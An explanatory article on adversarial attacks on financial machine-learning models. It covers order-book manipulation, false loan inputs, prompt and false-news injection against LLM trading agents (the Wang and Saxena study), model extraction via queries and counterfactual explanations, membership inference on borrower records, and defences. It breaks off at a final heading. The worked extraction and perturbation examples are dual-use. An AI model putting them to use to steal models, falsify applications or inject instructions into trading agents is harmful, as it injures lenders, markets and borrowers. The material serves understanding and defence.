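# Adversarial attacks on AI trading and credit-risk models, and how they could disrupt markets

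## How trading and credit-risk models work, and where attackers can reach them

Banks, funds, brokers and lenders use statistical models to predict prices, place trades and decide who may borrow. Many of these models use machine learning, which means developers fit the decision rule to past examples instead of writing it by hand. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a model. Usually the attacker supplies inputs that make the model decide wrongly, but some attackers want a copy of the model or personal data about the people in its training records. The harm may be limited to one firm's bad trade or bad loan, but it may spread if many firms run similar models or if one firm's forced sales push down prices for everyone else.

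Researchers developed most of these attacks on image classifiers, and attacking financial models is easier in some ways and harder in others. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* that someone who wants to fool a camera has to alter a physical object, such as a stop sign, and hope the alteration still works in the photograph. A trader's orders, by contrast, go straight from the exchange into other traders' models. But market data change from moment to moment, and an attacker who places orders risks real money.

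### One trade, from data to fill

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, describe a typical trading system as a chain of data preparation, prediction and execution. Prices and volumes arrive from an exchange, a broker or a data vendor, sometimes with company accounts or news. Software turns them into features, the numbers that the model takes as input. Their experimental system turned 25 one-minute price records into 17 features, including recent returns, the variability of the price and the slope of its trend. The alpha model, the part that predicts price movements, then forecast whether the stock would be higher or lower five minutes later, and was right about two-thirds of the time.

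Goldblum and colleagues had models predict whether a price would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34 to 37% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. They add that profitable models typically beat guessing by only a few percentage points. A model can therefore be worth running even if it is wrong most of the time, so a firm that looks only at the model's results would struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary bad week.

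Execution rules turn the forecast into an order, taking account of transaction costs, risk limits and regulation. According to Nehemya and colleagues, most firms still wrote these rules by hand. Suppose the forecast is "up" and the rules permit a purchase of 600 shares. The order goes to the exchange, which keeps an order book, a list of the unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. Here is a small invented example.

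| Side | Price | Shares on offer or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 800 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.01 | 300 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 600 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 900 |

An order to buy 600 shares at up to $10.02 takes all 300 shares offered at $10.01 and another 300 at $10.02. The buyer pays an average of $10.015 per share. The cheapest shares left now cost $10.02 instead of $10.01, and this change is called the order's price impact.

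The order book is also a model input. Goldblum and colleagues reduced each snapshot of it to a size-weighted average price. They multiplied each price by the number of shares at that price, added the results from both sides of the book, and divided by the total number of shares. For the book above, before the purchase, the average is $10.0037. Adding an order to sell 2,000 shares at $10.03 raises it to $10.0133, which changes the input to every model that uses this average, even though nobody has traded. If the seller intends to cancel the order before anyone buys, it is spoofing, which is illegal in the US.

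Some newer systems use a large language model for most of the steps from data to decision. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests an agent that receives a day's prices and technical indicators together with text from news and social media. The agent uses all of these inputs directly, including the text, which many older systems never used, to decide in a single step whether to buy, sell or hold, how many shares to trade, and at what prices to take a profit or cut a loss.

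### One loan application

A lending model runs more slowly than a trading model, and most of its inputs describe one person. Suppose someone applies to borrow $10,000 for a year. The applicant fills in the form's stated fields, such as income, employer, years in the present job and monthly rent. The lender may verify some of these against payslips or bank records, but checks cost money and put customers off, so other fields may go into the model as typed. A credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders, supplies existing debts and missed payments. The applicant cannot edit the bureau's data directly but can change it by paying down a credit card shortly before applying.

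The model uses all this to estimate the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. If the PD is 4% and the lender's cut-off is 6%, the application passes. The PD also helps set the interest rate. The expected loss is the PD times the share of the debt that the lender would lose in a default times the amount owed. If the lender would lose 60% of a $10,000 loan, the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $240, or 2.4% of the loan. The lender adds 7% for funding and running costs and 2% for profit, so the borrower pays 11.4%.

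Suppose the true PD is 8%, so the lender should have refused the loan. It priced the loan to cover an expected loss of $240, but the expected loss is actually $480, which turns its planned profit of $200 into an expected net loss of about $40. This is trivial on one loan, but the lender's books still show a PD of 4%, and nothing in them will look wrong until borrowers stop paying.

### How far these models are in use

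Sources often merge algorithmic trading with trading by machine learning, so their figures need care. Nehemya and colleagues call algorithmic trading the most common form of stock trading, but the term covers any program that trades by instructions, including one that sells a large holding in equal slices over an afternoon. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Union's financial-stability watchdog, separates the two partly by whether they always give the same answer to the same problem, which traditional algorithms do and machine learning may not. That distinction fits chatbots but fits price classifiers badly, because a classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. A safer test is whether people wrote the rule or fitted it to data.

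Little of the available data meets that test. Cecchetti and colleagues say the extent of AI's use in finance needs further analysis. They report that 13% of EU companies used some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier, but that survey excluded financial firms. Even an adoption rate for banks would not show how many use AI in lending decisions, because a bank that "uses AI" may be running a customer-service chatbot rather than a model that sets probabilities of default.

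In 2026, several American retail brokers opened customers' accounts to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Public began on 31 March (Public, 2026). Its customers describe a trigger and an action in plain English. The software asks for missing details, and nothing runs until the customer approves the finished plan, according to Public's guide to prompting (Public, 2026). An approved plan then runs the same way every time, according to Public's help page *Agents*. So a language model helps to write the rule, and ordinary automation trades on it. In the prompting guide, Public also announced an upcoming feature that would scan news and social media. In the guide's example, the agent would only add a stock "rumored to join the S&P 500" to a watchlist.

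Robinhood went further on 27 May, when it let customers connect outside agents to a separate, funded account (Robinhood, 2026). The agents could at first trade only shares, and they may place orders without the customer's input on each one. Robinhood says it does not supervise, monitor or audit them. The Information reported more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, or about one for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. In September Robinhood added its own agents, and *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that users could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. The setting that requires customers to approve each trade is on by default, according to Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*.

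In July, Interactive Brokers (2026) allowed clients to connect almost any AI tool, but the client still had to turn each drafted instruction into an order. In October, it dropped that step for eligible clients, whose connected AI may now send orders in more than 75,000 stocks, options and exchange-traded funds from a ring-fenced part of the account (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Charles Schwab has been more cautious. That month, its chief executive said the firm was blocking agents that tried to log in as clients (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Schwab has since begun a small pilot of an authorised connection for users of Anthropic's Claude. The connection keeps the client involved in each trade, according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server*.

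These announcements show what customers may do, but not how much money the agents control or what share of orders they send. The only available count, from Robinhood, is of accounts.

### How a small change reverses a decision

Take a lender whose model is a plain weighted sum:

risk score = 3 × (debt ÷ yearly income) + 0.5 × (missed payments) − 0.2 × (years in present job)

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 1.00. An applicant with debts of $12,000, an income of $30,000, one missed payment and three years in the job scores 1.20 + 0.50 − 0.60 = 1.10 and is refused. If the applicant states an income of $33,000 instead, the first term falls to 1.09 and the score to 0.99, so the lender accepts, although the applicant's ability to repay has not changed.

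The extra $3,000 is a perturbation, the change that an attacker adds to an input. The altered application is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gives a wrong answer. In any linear model, changing the inputs moves the score by the sum of each change times its weight, so many tiny changes can move the score as much as one large one. The trading models of Goldblum and colleagues take 6,000 values at a time. If each had a weight of 0.001 and an attacker could move each by 0.02 in the useful direction, the score would move by 0.12, enough to close the gap of 0.10 in the loan example. An attacker has less freedom in a real order book, because an order placed at one moment stays in later snapshots until somebody fills it or the trader cancels it.

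How the attacker finds the right change depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the formula and can use it to calculate that any stated income above about $32,730 will work. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only supply inputs and perhaps see outputs. One option is to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and prepare the attack on that. This relies on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others. It often works in a case like this one because two lenders who fit models to similar borrowers will probably both find that heavy debt predicts default, so understating the debt burden improves an application's score with both.

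Live prices are also hard to attack because the attacker does not know what the next minute's data will be. Nehemya and colleagues used a universal perturbation, one fixed change that works on many inputs. They computed it from earlier prices and then added it to data they had not used to compute it.

Studies define attack success differently, which can change the reported rate substantially. Wang and Saxena count an attack as successful if the agent's action or number of shares differs from what it chose without the false text. Nehemya and colleagues count every input that gets the forecast the attacker wanted, even if the model would have given that forecast anyway. Their test data is half rises and half falls, so their measure would show a success rate somewhere near 50% even without an attack.

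### Who can reach what

Few attackers can touch every stage of these systems. The table sets out the main positions from which someone could attack, in rough outline.

| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | Access needed | Gain sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another trader | The order book, and so the inputs of models that use it | A trading account and enough capital to back the orders | Profit from trades that the misled models make |
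| Whoever controls a data feed | Prices or news on their way to one firm or to many | Control of a broker or vendor, or a break-in to the connection | Profit at the misled firms' expense, or sabotage |
| Anyone who can publish text | News and posts that language models take as evidence | A public account | Profit on a position taken beforehand |
| A loan applicant | Stated fields, documents and, slowly, bureau data | An application | Approval, a larger loan or a lower rate |
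| A paying user of a scoring service | The scores that the service returns for chosen inputs | A subscription or customer account | A copy of the model, or facts about people in its training data |
| An insider | Training data, model settings, cut-offs and execution rules | A job or a contractor's login | Money from selling the model, bribes, or hidden losses |

Control of the data feed gives an outside attacker the most power, but it is probably the hardest outside position to get. Nehemya and colleagues consider an intruder between a broker and one customer, a dishonest broker, and an intruder who has taken over an honest broker's systems. A dishonest or compromised broker could mislead every trader who uses its data. An attacker who only places orders can't control the feed, but doesn't need to break in, because the exchange sends the misleading data created by those orders to everyone.

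Publishing text requires the least from an attacker. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post text where the agent's news software will find it, and who has no knowledge of the model and no trading capital. The attacker can use prompt injection, which is text that tries to give a language model new instructions, or information injection, which is false but ordinary-looking content with no instructions in it. For an agent whose task is to trade on news, acting on a false report is part of the task, but following injected instructions is not.

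Of the attackers in the table, normally only an insider can corrupt the data on which developers train a model. The effects of this attack, called data poisoning, last until somebody retrains the model on clean data. The others mostly corrupt the data that a finished model takes in, which is called input manipulation, or learn from the model's answers.

One person can also hold several of these positions. An applicant who pays for access to a scoring service could build a surrogate model from its scores, test different versions of an application on that model, and send the lender only the version that passes.

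## Copying a proprietary model by querying it

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers to queries, without seeing its code or training data. An applicant who builds a surrogate model from a scoring service's answers is doing this. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave the attack its modern form and tried it on two commercial services, Amazon's and BigML's, which hosted models for their customers. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. The number of queries needed depends mainly on the type of model and how much each answer reveals.

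### Solving for the weights of a credit score

Many credit scores are logistic regressions. The model adds a constant, called the intercept, to a weighted sum of the features and converts the total, z, into a probability of default:

PD = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The conversion can be reversed using z = ln(PD ÷ (1 − PD)), so anyone who receives the PD can calculate z. Because z is a weighted sum of the features plus an intercept, each query gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept. A model with d features has d weights and one intercept, so finding them all takes d + 1 equations, as long as no equation can be derived from the others.

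Suppose a vendor's score uses two features, the applicant's debt as a share of yearly income and the share of the credit-card limit in use. The attacker submits three invented applicants.

| Debt ÷ income | Card limit in use | PD returned | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.80% | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 26.89% | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.74% | −3 |

When both features are zero, z equals the intercept, −4. Raising debt from 0 to 1 raises z by 3, so the weight on debt is 3, and the same reasoning gives card use a weight of 1. The attacker can now score anyone without querying the model again. Someone who has debts of 40% of income and uses half their card limit has z = 1.2 + 0.5 − 4 = −2.3, which is a PD of 9.1%. If a lender refuses everyone with a PD above 6%, where z is about −2.75, it refuses anyone for whom 3 × debt + card use is more than 1.25.

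Tramèr and colleagues did this to logistic models trained on a range of public data sets. The copies made the same decision as the original on every input tested, after 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At the time, Google let model owners charge other users as little as $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so a copy at that price would have cost less than ten cents. The cost depends on the number of features, not on the size of the training data.

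Services often transform the inputs before scoring them, which adds some work for an attacker. Amazon's service sorted each numerical feature into bands and gave every band its own weight, as many credit scorecards do. The attackers found the edges of the bands by searching each feature for the values at which the output jumped. Including this step, copying a model that predicted people's income bracket from census data took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15.

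### Copying from decisions alone

If the service returns only "accept" or "reject", the attacker cannot solve for z but can still search for the point where the answer changes. With no card use, the lender above accepts a debt share of 0 and refuses a debt share of 1. The attacker tries 0.5, keeps whichever half of the range contains the change, and repeats. Ten queries locate the threshold, 0.416, to within 0.001. Ten more queries with half the card limit in use locate a second threshold at about 0.250. The straight line through these two points is the decision boundary, which separates accepted applications from refused ones.

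That took 20 queries instead of three, and the copy predicts decisions but not PDs, because weights of 3 and 1 with a limit of 1.25 give the same decisions as weights of 6 and 2 with a limit of 2.5. A competitor could not price loans with it. For the logistic models of Tramèr and colleagues, searches of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. They also trained surrogates, queried the original on the cases where the surrogates' predictions were least certain, and retrained them on the results. After 827 queries on average, the surrogates agreed with the original on more than 99% of test inputs.

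A lender reveals more about its model by quoting an interest rate than by only approving or rejecting a loan. In the pricing example in the previous section, the rate of 11.4% was made up of 9% for costs and profit and 2.4% for expected loss. A competitor who guessed the 9% and knew that the lender expects to lose 60% of a defaulted loan could calculate the PD of 4% from the quote.

### Trees and neural networks

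A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of thresholds until each one reaches a group called a leaf, and everyone in a leaf gets the same score. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf. If changing one field alters the score, the application has moved to another leaf, so a threshold lies between the old value and the new one. Repeating this search for every field maps the tree. They needed 1,150 queries and under 11 minutes to make an exact copy of a 26-leaf tree trained on records of 1,000 German loan applicants. A 318-leaf tree trained on tax data took 29,609 queries.

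Neural networks pass the features through layers of simple units, and the resulting equations can't be solved directly, so the attacker trains a surrogate until its outputs match those of the original. For networks with a single layer of 20 hidden units, the surrogate agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs after an average of 5,410 queries. When the networks returned only their decisions, agreement was about 99% after an average of 108,200 queries, which may be too many for copying the model to be cheaper than paying for the service.

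### What a counterfactual explanation gives away

A counterfactual explanation describes to a refused applicant what change in the application would have reversed the decision. The software that generates it usually looks for the smallest such change, so the explanation describes a point on the model's decision boundary or just beyond it. An attacker who has the explanation therefore doesn't need to search for the boundary.

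Suppose an applicant has debts of 55% of income and has used 60% of the card limit. The lender's sum is 3 × 0.55 + 0.60 = 2.25, well over the lender's limit of 1.25. If the software measures distance in a straight line, the nearest acceptable application has debts of 25% and card use of 50%. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the two changes, 30 points and 10 points, are in the same ratio as the two weights. This one explanation therefore reveals that debt counts three times as much as card use and gives a point on the boundary, which together are enough to work out the lender's whole decision rule.

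Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that a single explanation is enough to copy a linear model with any number of features, if the software uses a smooth measure of distance such as this one. If the software instead minimises the sum of the changes, it would tell the same applicant to cut debt to about 22% and leave the card alone. An attacker would learn from this that debt matters more, but not how much more, and would need up to d + 1 explanations for d features, as many as when the service returns probabilities. Otto and colleagues also show that the number of queries doubles for explanations with a safety margin, which still hold if the applicant's circumstances shift a little.

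The proofs assume that every feature can take any value and that the software always finds the true nearest point. Tick boxes on a lender's form, or software that never suggests changing one's age, break those assumptions, and copying the model would then take more work. But the result matters for banks. Linear models are the easiest to copy, and Otto and colleagues point out that regulation pushes banks towards them because people can understand them.

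Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, ran the first experiments on nonlinear models. They trained neural networks on three public data sets, including the records of 29,986 Taiwanese credit-card customers. They queried each network with records held back from training, and trained a copy on the queries, the decisions and the explanations. They measured fidelity, the share of test cases in which the copy and the original make the same decision. The table gives their results for an attacker who knows the network's architecture, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for copies trained without the explanations.

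| What the model predicts | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Decisions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 97.1% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |
| Income over $50,000 | 89.0% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending | 87.1% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 71.4% (1,192 queries) |

The credit-card figures are less impressive than they look. About 78% of those customers did not default, and the copy made from decisions alone correctly predicted whether a customer would default 77.9% of the time, so it had probably learned to predict that nobody defaults. Its fidelity was still 88.5%, because the original seldom predicted a default either. The result is better read as a drop in disagreements with the original, from 11.5% of cases to 1.4% with 1,000 explanations. Even that drop overstates the benefit of explanations, since a well-made copy from decisions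 alone should disagree with the original in fewer than 11.5% of cases.

The attacker in these tests also had a supply of realistic applicants. When Aïvodji and colleagues used randomly generated applicants instead, fidelity on the income data was only 84 to 86% after 1,000 queries. Knowing the network's architecture made little difference.

*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) addresses a weakness in this method. A refused applicant may be far from the boundary, while the counterfactual explanation is right next to it. A surrogate trained on both tends to put its boundary halfway between them, which is too far from the explanation. *DualCF* therefore submits the explanation as a new query and asks for its counterfactual, which produces two points close to the boundary on opposite sides. For a linear model, one such pair gives an exact copy, since the midpoint lies on the boundary and the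 line between the points shows which way the boundary faces. The paper also tested neural networks on five data sets, two of them about consumer credit. Averaged over 100 runs, its copies agreed with the original more closely than those from earlier methods when queries were few, but the advantage shrank with more queries. The method also needs a lender that will tell an approved applicant how to get refused, which few lenders would have any reason to do.

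Explanations also make tree models easier to copy. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, start with the full range of possible applications and ask for the nearest counterfactual to the application in the middle. It must lie at one of the tree's thresholds, so they split the range there and repeat this in each part until no part contains a counterfactual. The finished copy is provably exact. On public data sets, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the tree attack of Tramèr and colleagues. It also copied random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, but the forest tests used only one data set, with five features.

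The worst case takes many more queries, because the number can grow with the product of the number of thresholds on each feature. Ten features with four thresholds each could take around a million. The attack also requires software that returns the nearest counterfactual inside any region the attacker names. Ordinary explanations to loan applicants don't work like that, so the result is better read as a limit on what explanations could leak than as a forecast of what a thief would get from a bank.

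### The duty to explain a refusal

Lenders in the United States cannot withhold explanations entirely, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Under the official commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. A notice can therefore cite excessive debt relative to income without stating how much less debt would have been acceptable. It reveals which features mattered most for one person but gives no point on the model's decision boundary, so it is much less useful than a counterfactual to someone trying to copy the model.

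European law may require more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the EU Court of Justice in February 2025, a mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough, which comes close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' rights case by case. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

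So the ruling spares companies from publishing their formulas but steers them towards giving the type of explanation that researchers have used to rebuild models. The practical danger depends on how many explanations an attacker can collect. A person who applies for one loan gets one explanation, so collecting 250 would take 250 applications, each tied to a name and a credit record. An online eligibility checker would be a far easier target if it let visitors try different incomes and debts and told them each time what to change.

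### Inferring a trading strategy from its orders

Outsiders can rarely query a trading firm's models. A fund's alpha model sends its price forecasts only to the fund's own execution software. If the fund buys its forecasts from a vendor, a competitor can subscribe too and apply the methods above. Otherwise the competitor has to obtain the code or infer the strategy from the fund's orders.

There is little evidence that anyone can copy a firm's trading strategy from its orders. None of the studies below did so with a real firm's orders, and most used simulated markets. Simulation removes what may be the hardest step, identifying which orders came from the same firm, because an exchange's public data generally do not name the trader behind each order.

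Wilinski and Kanniainen (2025), in *Prospects of Imitating Trading Agents in the Stock Market*, simulated 1,590 traders and marked every order from the trader they wanted to imitate. They trained a model on 1,000 simulated days and tested it on 200 more. It reproduced the sizes of the trader's orders well but underestimated how often the trader cancelled orders, and its predictions varied widely. The researchers left out the timing of orders. Most of the checks concerned "noise traders", who act at random. Matching their average behaviour is weak evidence that the method could copy a trader who has a strategy.

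*FlowHFT* (2025) trained a model to imitate two textbook strategies for market making, which means offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the difference between the two prices. In simulation, the imitations performed almost as well as the originals. However, the model was trained on complete data about what each strategy did, and the formulas for both strategies are already public.

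Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, tried to recover a trader's goal, including how the trader weighed completed trades against the risk of holding too much stock. Two of their three methods recovered the more realistic version of the goal. But their market had only one buy price, one sell price and three other traders, and each run lasted at most five steps.

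The best real data come from funds that must report what they own. Scholl, Mahfouz and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Manage Investment Portfolios beyond Simple Utility Functions*, studied the holdings of 1,436 American mutual funds between 2010 and 2024. Their model summarised each fund's behaviour in eight numbers, which distinguished funds that buy fast-growing companies from funds that buy cheap ones. The numbers also reflected habits that the funds don't advertise, such as how much they trade and how concentrated their portfolios are. But the researchers found that assuming a fund would keep its previous portfolio was a surprisingly strong prediction. Knowing a fund's style is not enough to predict what it will buy in the next ten seconds.

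An observer can learn something useful about a strategy without copying it. Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, shows mathematically that a record of trades and prices is enough to tell whether a linear strategy, on balance, uses up other traders' standing offers or supplies offers for others to use. The method doesn't require the signal behind the trades, but it does require a record of which trades belong to the strategy, which brokers and regulators have but competitors normally don't.

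### Extraction in practice and the value of a copy

Outside finance, AI companies have reported large-scale attempts to copy their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own models. The same month, Google described a campaign that had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy its reasoning. Unlike solving for a model's weights, this method imitates the model's abilities without reproducing its parameters. These are the targeted companies' own accounts, but they suggest that copying through queries is an established practice when the potential gain is large enough. There seems to be no public case of a lender's or trading firm's model being copied this way.

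A copied credit model may be worth less than it seems. At the 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, a lender that scored a million applicants a year would save $500 in fees by using a copy. The copy also needs the same inputs as the original, so the thief would still have to pay credit bureaus for applicants' records. The copy goes out of date when the owner retrains the original.

A competitor could gain more by predicting the owner's prices. Suppose the owner estimates a borrower's PD at 4% and charges 11.4%, while the competitor has better data and knows the PD is 2%. With the same costs and profit margin, the competitor could lend at 10.2%. If it can predict the owner's quote, it can offer 11.3% instead and still win the customer, earning an extra $110 a year on a $10,000 loan. The owner loses the borrowers it overcharges and keeps those whose risk it has underestimated, so its losses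 rise even though its model has not changed.

Trading strategies can be worth far more, and copying does them more damage, because two firms that trade on the same mispricing share the profit and make it disappear sooner. In 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had moved there, over a strategy for trading Indian options that had reportedly earned about $1 billion the previous year. Jane Street said its profits fell sharply after Millennium began to compete. The defendants denied taking any secrets, and the parties settled that December. If the strategy was stolen, it was through what the two traders knew, which is much easier than inferring a strategy from a firm's orders.

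A thief may also want the copy as a tool for other attacks, such as recovering personal data or preparing a false loan application. A rough copy can be enough. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues in which copies that matched about 80% of a neural network's answers could be used to prepare inputs that fooled the original.

### How well the defences work

Limits on the number of queries do little to protect simple scoring models. Tramèr and colleagues could copy any of their logistic models with two possible outcomes using 113 queries, as long as they received probabilities and could supply the features directly. A lender that buys credit scores may well send more than that in a morning. Limits better protect neural networks that return only decisions, which took more than 100,000 queries on average to copy well, but a thief can spread the queries over many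 accounts, as Anthropic's experience shows. Lenders can guard against this better than scoring services, because they can tie each decision to a verified person, and false identities cost much more than false email addresses.

Rounding the answers makes copies less exact. If the vendor in the first example rounded PDs to whole percentages, the three answers would be 2%, 27% and 5%, and the attacker would calculate weights of 2.90 and 0.95 instead of 3 and 1. The copy would put the debt limit for someone with no card use at 39.4% of income instead of 41.6%, and would misjudge only applicants between the two limits. An attacker could do better by inventing applicants with PDs near 50%, where rounding changes z by at most 0.02, compared with up to 0.29 at a PD of 2%. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to protect logistic models that choose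 among several classes. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from decisions alone. Rounding protected most of the decision trees better, because it gave different leaves the same score and the attackers could no longer tell them apart.

The owner can also withhold anything that honest customers don't need. BigML let users leave fields blank, which helped the attackers explore trees from the top down. Without blank fields, the German credit tree would have taken 1,722 queries instead of 1,150, and the large tax tree 101,057 instead of 29,609. Lenders that offer counterfactuals can choose software that minimises the sum of the changes. Its advice tends to concentrate on one feature, which is probably easier for an applicant to follow and, according to Otto and colleagues' results, also reveals less about the model.

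Watermarking is meant to expose copying afterwards, not prevent it. The owner trains the model to give distinctive answers to a few secret inputs, and can then identify a copy because it gives the same answers. But the owner has to be able to query the suspected copy, and Aïvodji and colleagues point out that this is impossible if the thief uses it only in-house. A competing lender or trading firm would keep its copy in-house.

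The remaining defense is to monitor for unusual queries. Someone who submits the same application ten times with slightly different debts is easy to detect. But the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues uses a few hundred realistic applications, which the attacker can choose in advance and submit in any order. They argue, but did not test, that these queries would be hard to distinguish from normal business, especially if the attacker divided them among several accounts. Monitoring could also flag honest borrowers, who have good reason to try ten slightly different debts if they want to know how much to pay off before applying.

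## Recovering borrowers' personal data from credit models

Developers train credit models on the records of past borrowers, and the models' outputs can reveal information about those people. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a person's record was in its training data. Attribute inference, also called model inversion, uses the model's output and the fields the attacker already knows to infer an unknown field of someone's record. Explanation linkage can happen when a lender's software bases a counterfactual explanation on a real customer, whom the refused applicant may then recognise.

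### Was this borrower in the training data?

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, especially when they are overfitted, meaning they have learned the quirks of those records as well as the general pattern. A decision tree grown until every leaf holds one past borrower gives each of them a PD of 0% or 100%, depending on whether they repaid, and is often wrong about new borrowers. A formula with two weights fitted to 100,000 borrowers would hardly change if one of them were removed, so it reveals almost nothing about any one person. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names overfitting as a main cause of membership inference. It also describes an experiment in which decision trees leaked more information than models that are harder to understand.

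The usual attack comes from *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. In later versions, the attacker trains some shadow models with the borrower's record and some without it, then compares their predictions. Suppose a borrower defaulted and the lender's model gives her a 70% probability of default. If predictions near 70% are eight times as common among shadow models trained with her record as among those trained without it, the odds that the lender's model was trained on it rise eightfold. An attacker who initially put the probability at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) would now put it at about 7.5% (odds of 8 to 99). The attack requires her record, often including whether she repaid, so the attacker already knows a lot about her.

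Researchers usually test such attacks on equal numbers of members (people whose records were in the data) and non-members, so guessing scores 50%. Suppose three attacks each score 60% on this test, and an attacker tries them on a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the data.

| Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy in the balanced test | People flagged on the list | Share of them really in the data |
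|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 4,020 | 1.5% |
| 21% | 1% | 60% | 120 | 17.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 60% | 20 | 100% |

The attack in the top row flags 60 members and 3,960 other people, so being flagged raises the chance that someone is in the data from 1% to only 1.5%. The attack in the bottom row flags just 20 of the 100 members, but no one else. The share of flagged people who are members depends as much on the base rate as on the attack. If half the people on the list were in the data, 60% of those the top-row attack flagged would be members.

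For this reason, recent studies report the share of members an attack flags when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. Random guessing would also flag 1% of members. The studies also report the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

### Results on credit data

In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN, a model that takes a lender's past records as examples alongside each new application, without being retrained. The attacker therefore tries to find out whether a particular record was among the examples. The table gives their results on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants.

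| What the attacker can do | AUC | Members flagged at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| See decisions only | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| See probabilities | 0.66 | 4.7% |
| See probabilities and add 5 false copies of the record | 0.96 | 61.4% |
| See probabilities and add 20 false copies | 1.00 | 99.8% |

The paper also gives a higher figure, 10.9%, on the same data for the attacker who sees only probabilities. Even the lower figure is well above guessing, but at that rate an attack on the list of 10,000 people would flag about 5 members along with 99 non-members.

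The false copies give the wrong outcome for the borrower. If the true record is also in the training data, it partly offsets them, and an attacker can see this in the model's answer. But anyone who can add records to a lender's data can probably already read it. The attack would matter more if several lenders pooled their records and each could add to the pool without seeing the others' records.

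A larger data set does not reliably prevent attackers from identifying which records were used to train a model. On a bank-marketing data set with 45,211 records, an attacker who could see the model's predicted probabilities still identified 8.6% of the training records, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Counterfactual explanations, which also help to expose the model itself, give the attacker another signal, the distance between an applicant and the suggested change. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 attacks that use explanations. In one, on applications for home-equity credit lines, this distance gave an AUC of 0.679 and identified 5.13% of members (people in the training data) at a 1% false positive rate. But Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, tested a distance attack on the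 same data with four types of explanation software, and overall it did no better than guessing. They also tested an attacker who never queries the model and only collects explanations written for other people, which gave an AUC between 0.49 and 0.53 on the credit-line data. The best result came from software that returns training records as explanations, so the leak depends heavily on which software the lender uses.

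A low average success rate can also hide a serious risk to a few people. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of a lender's 100,000 training records with near certainty and guesses about the rest. Its accuracy in a balanced test would be barely over 50%, yet it would expose 1,000 people, probably those with unusual records. If only one 23-year-old in the data ever borrowed $400,000, the model's prediction for anyone similar depends largely on whether that person repaid. Oksuz and colleagues note that studies repeatedly find more leakage for outliers and difficult cases, and they want researchers to publish how risk varies between people as well as the average.

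### Language models trained on customer records

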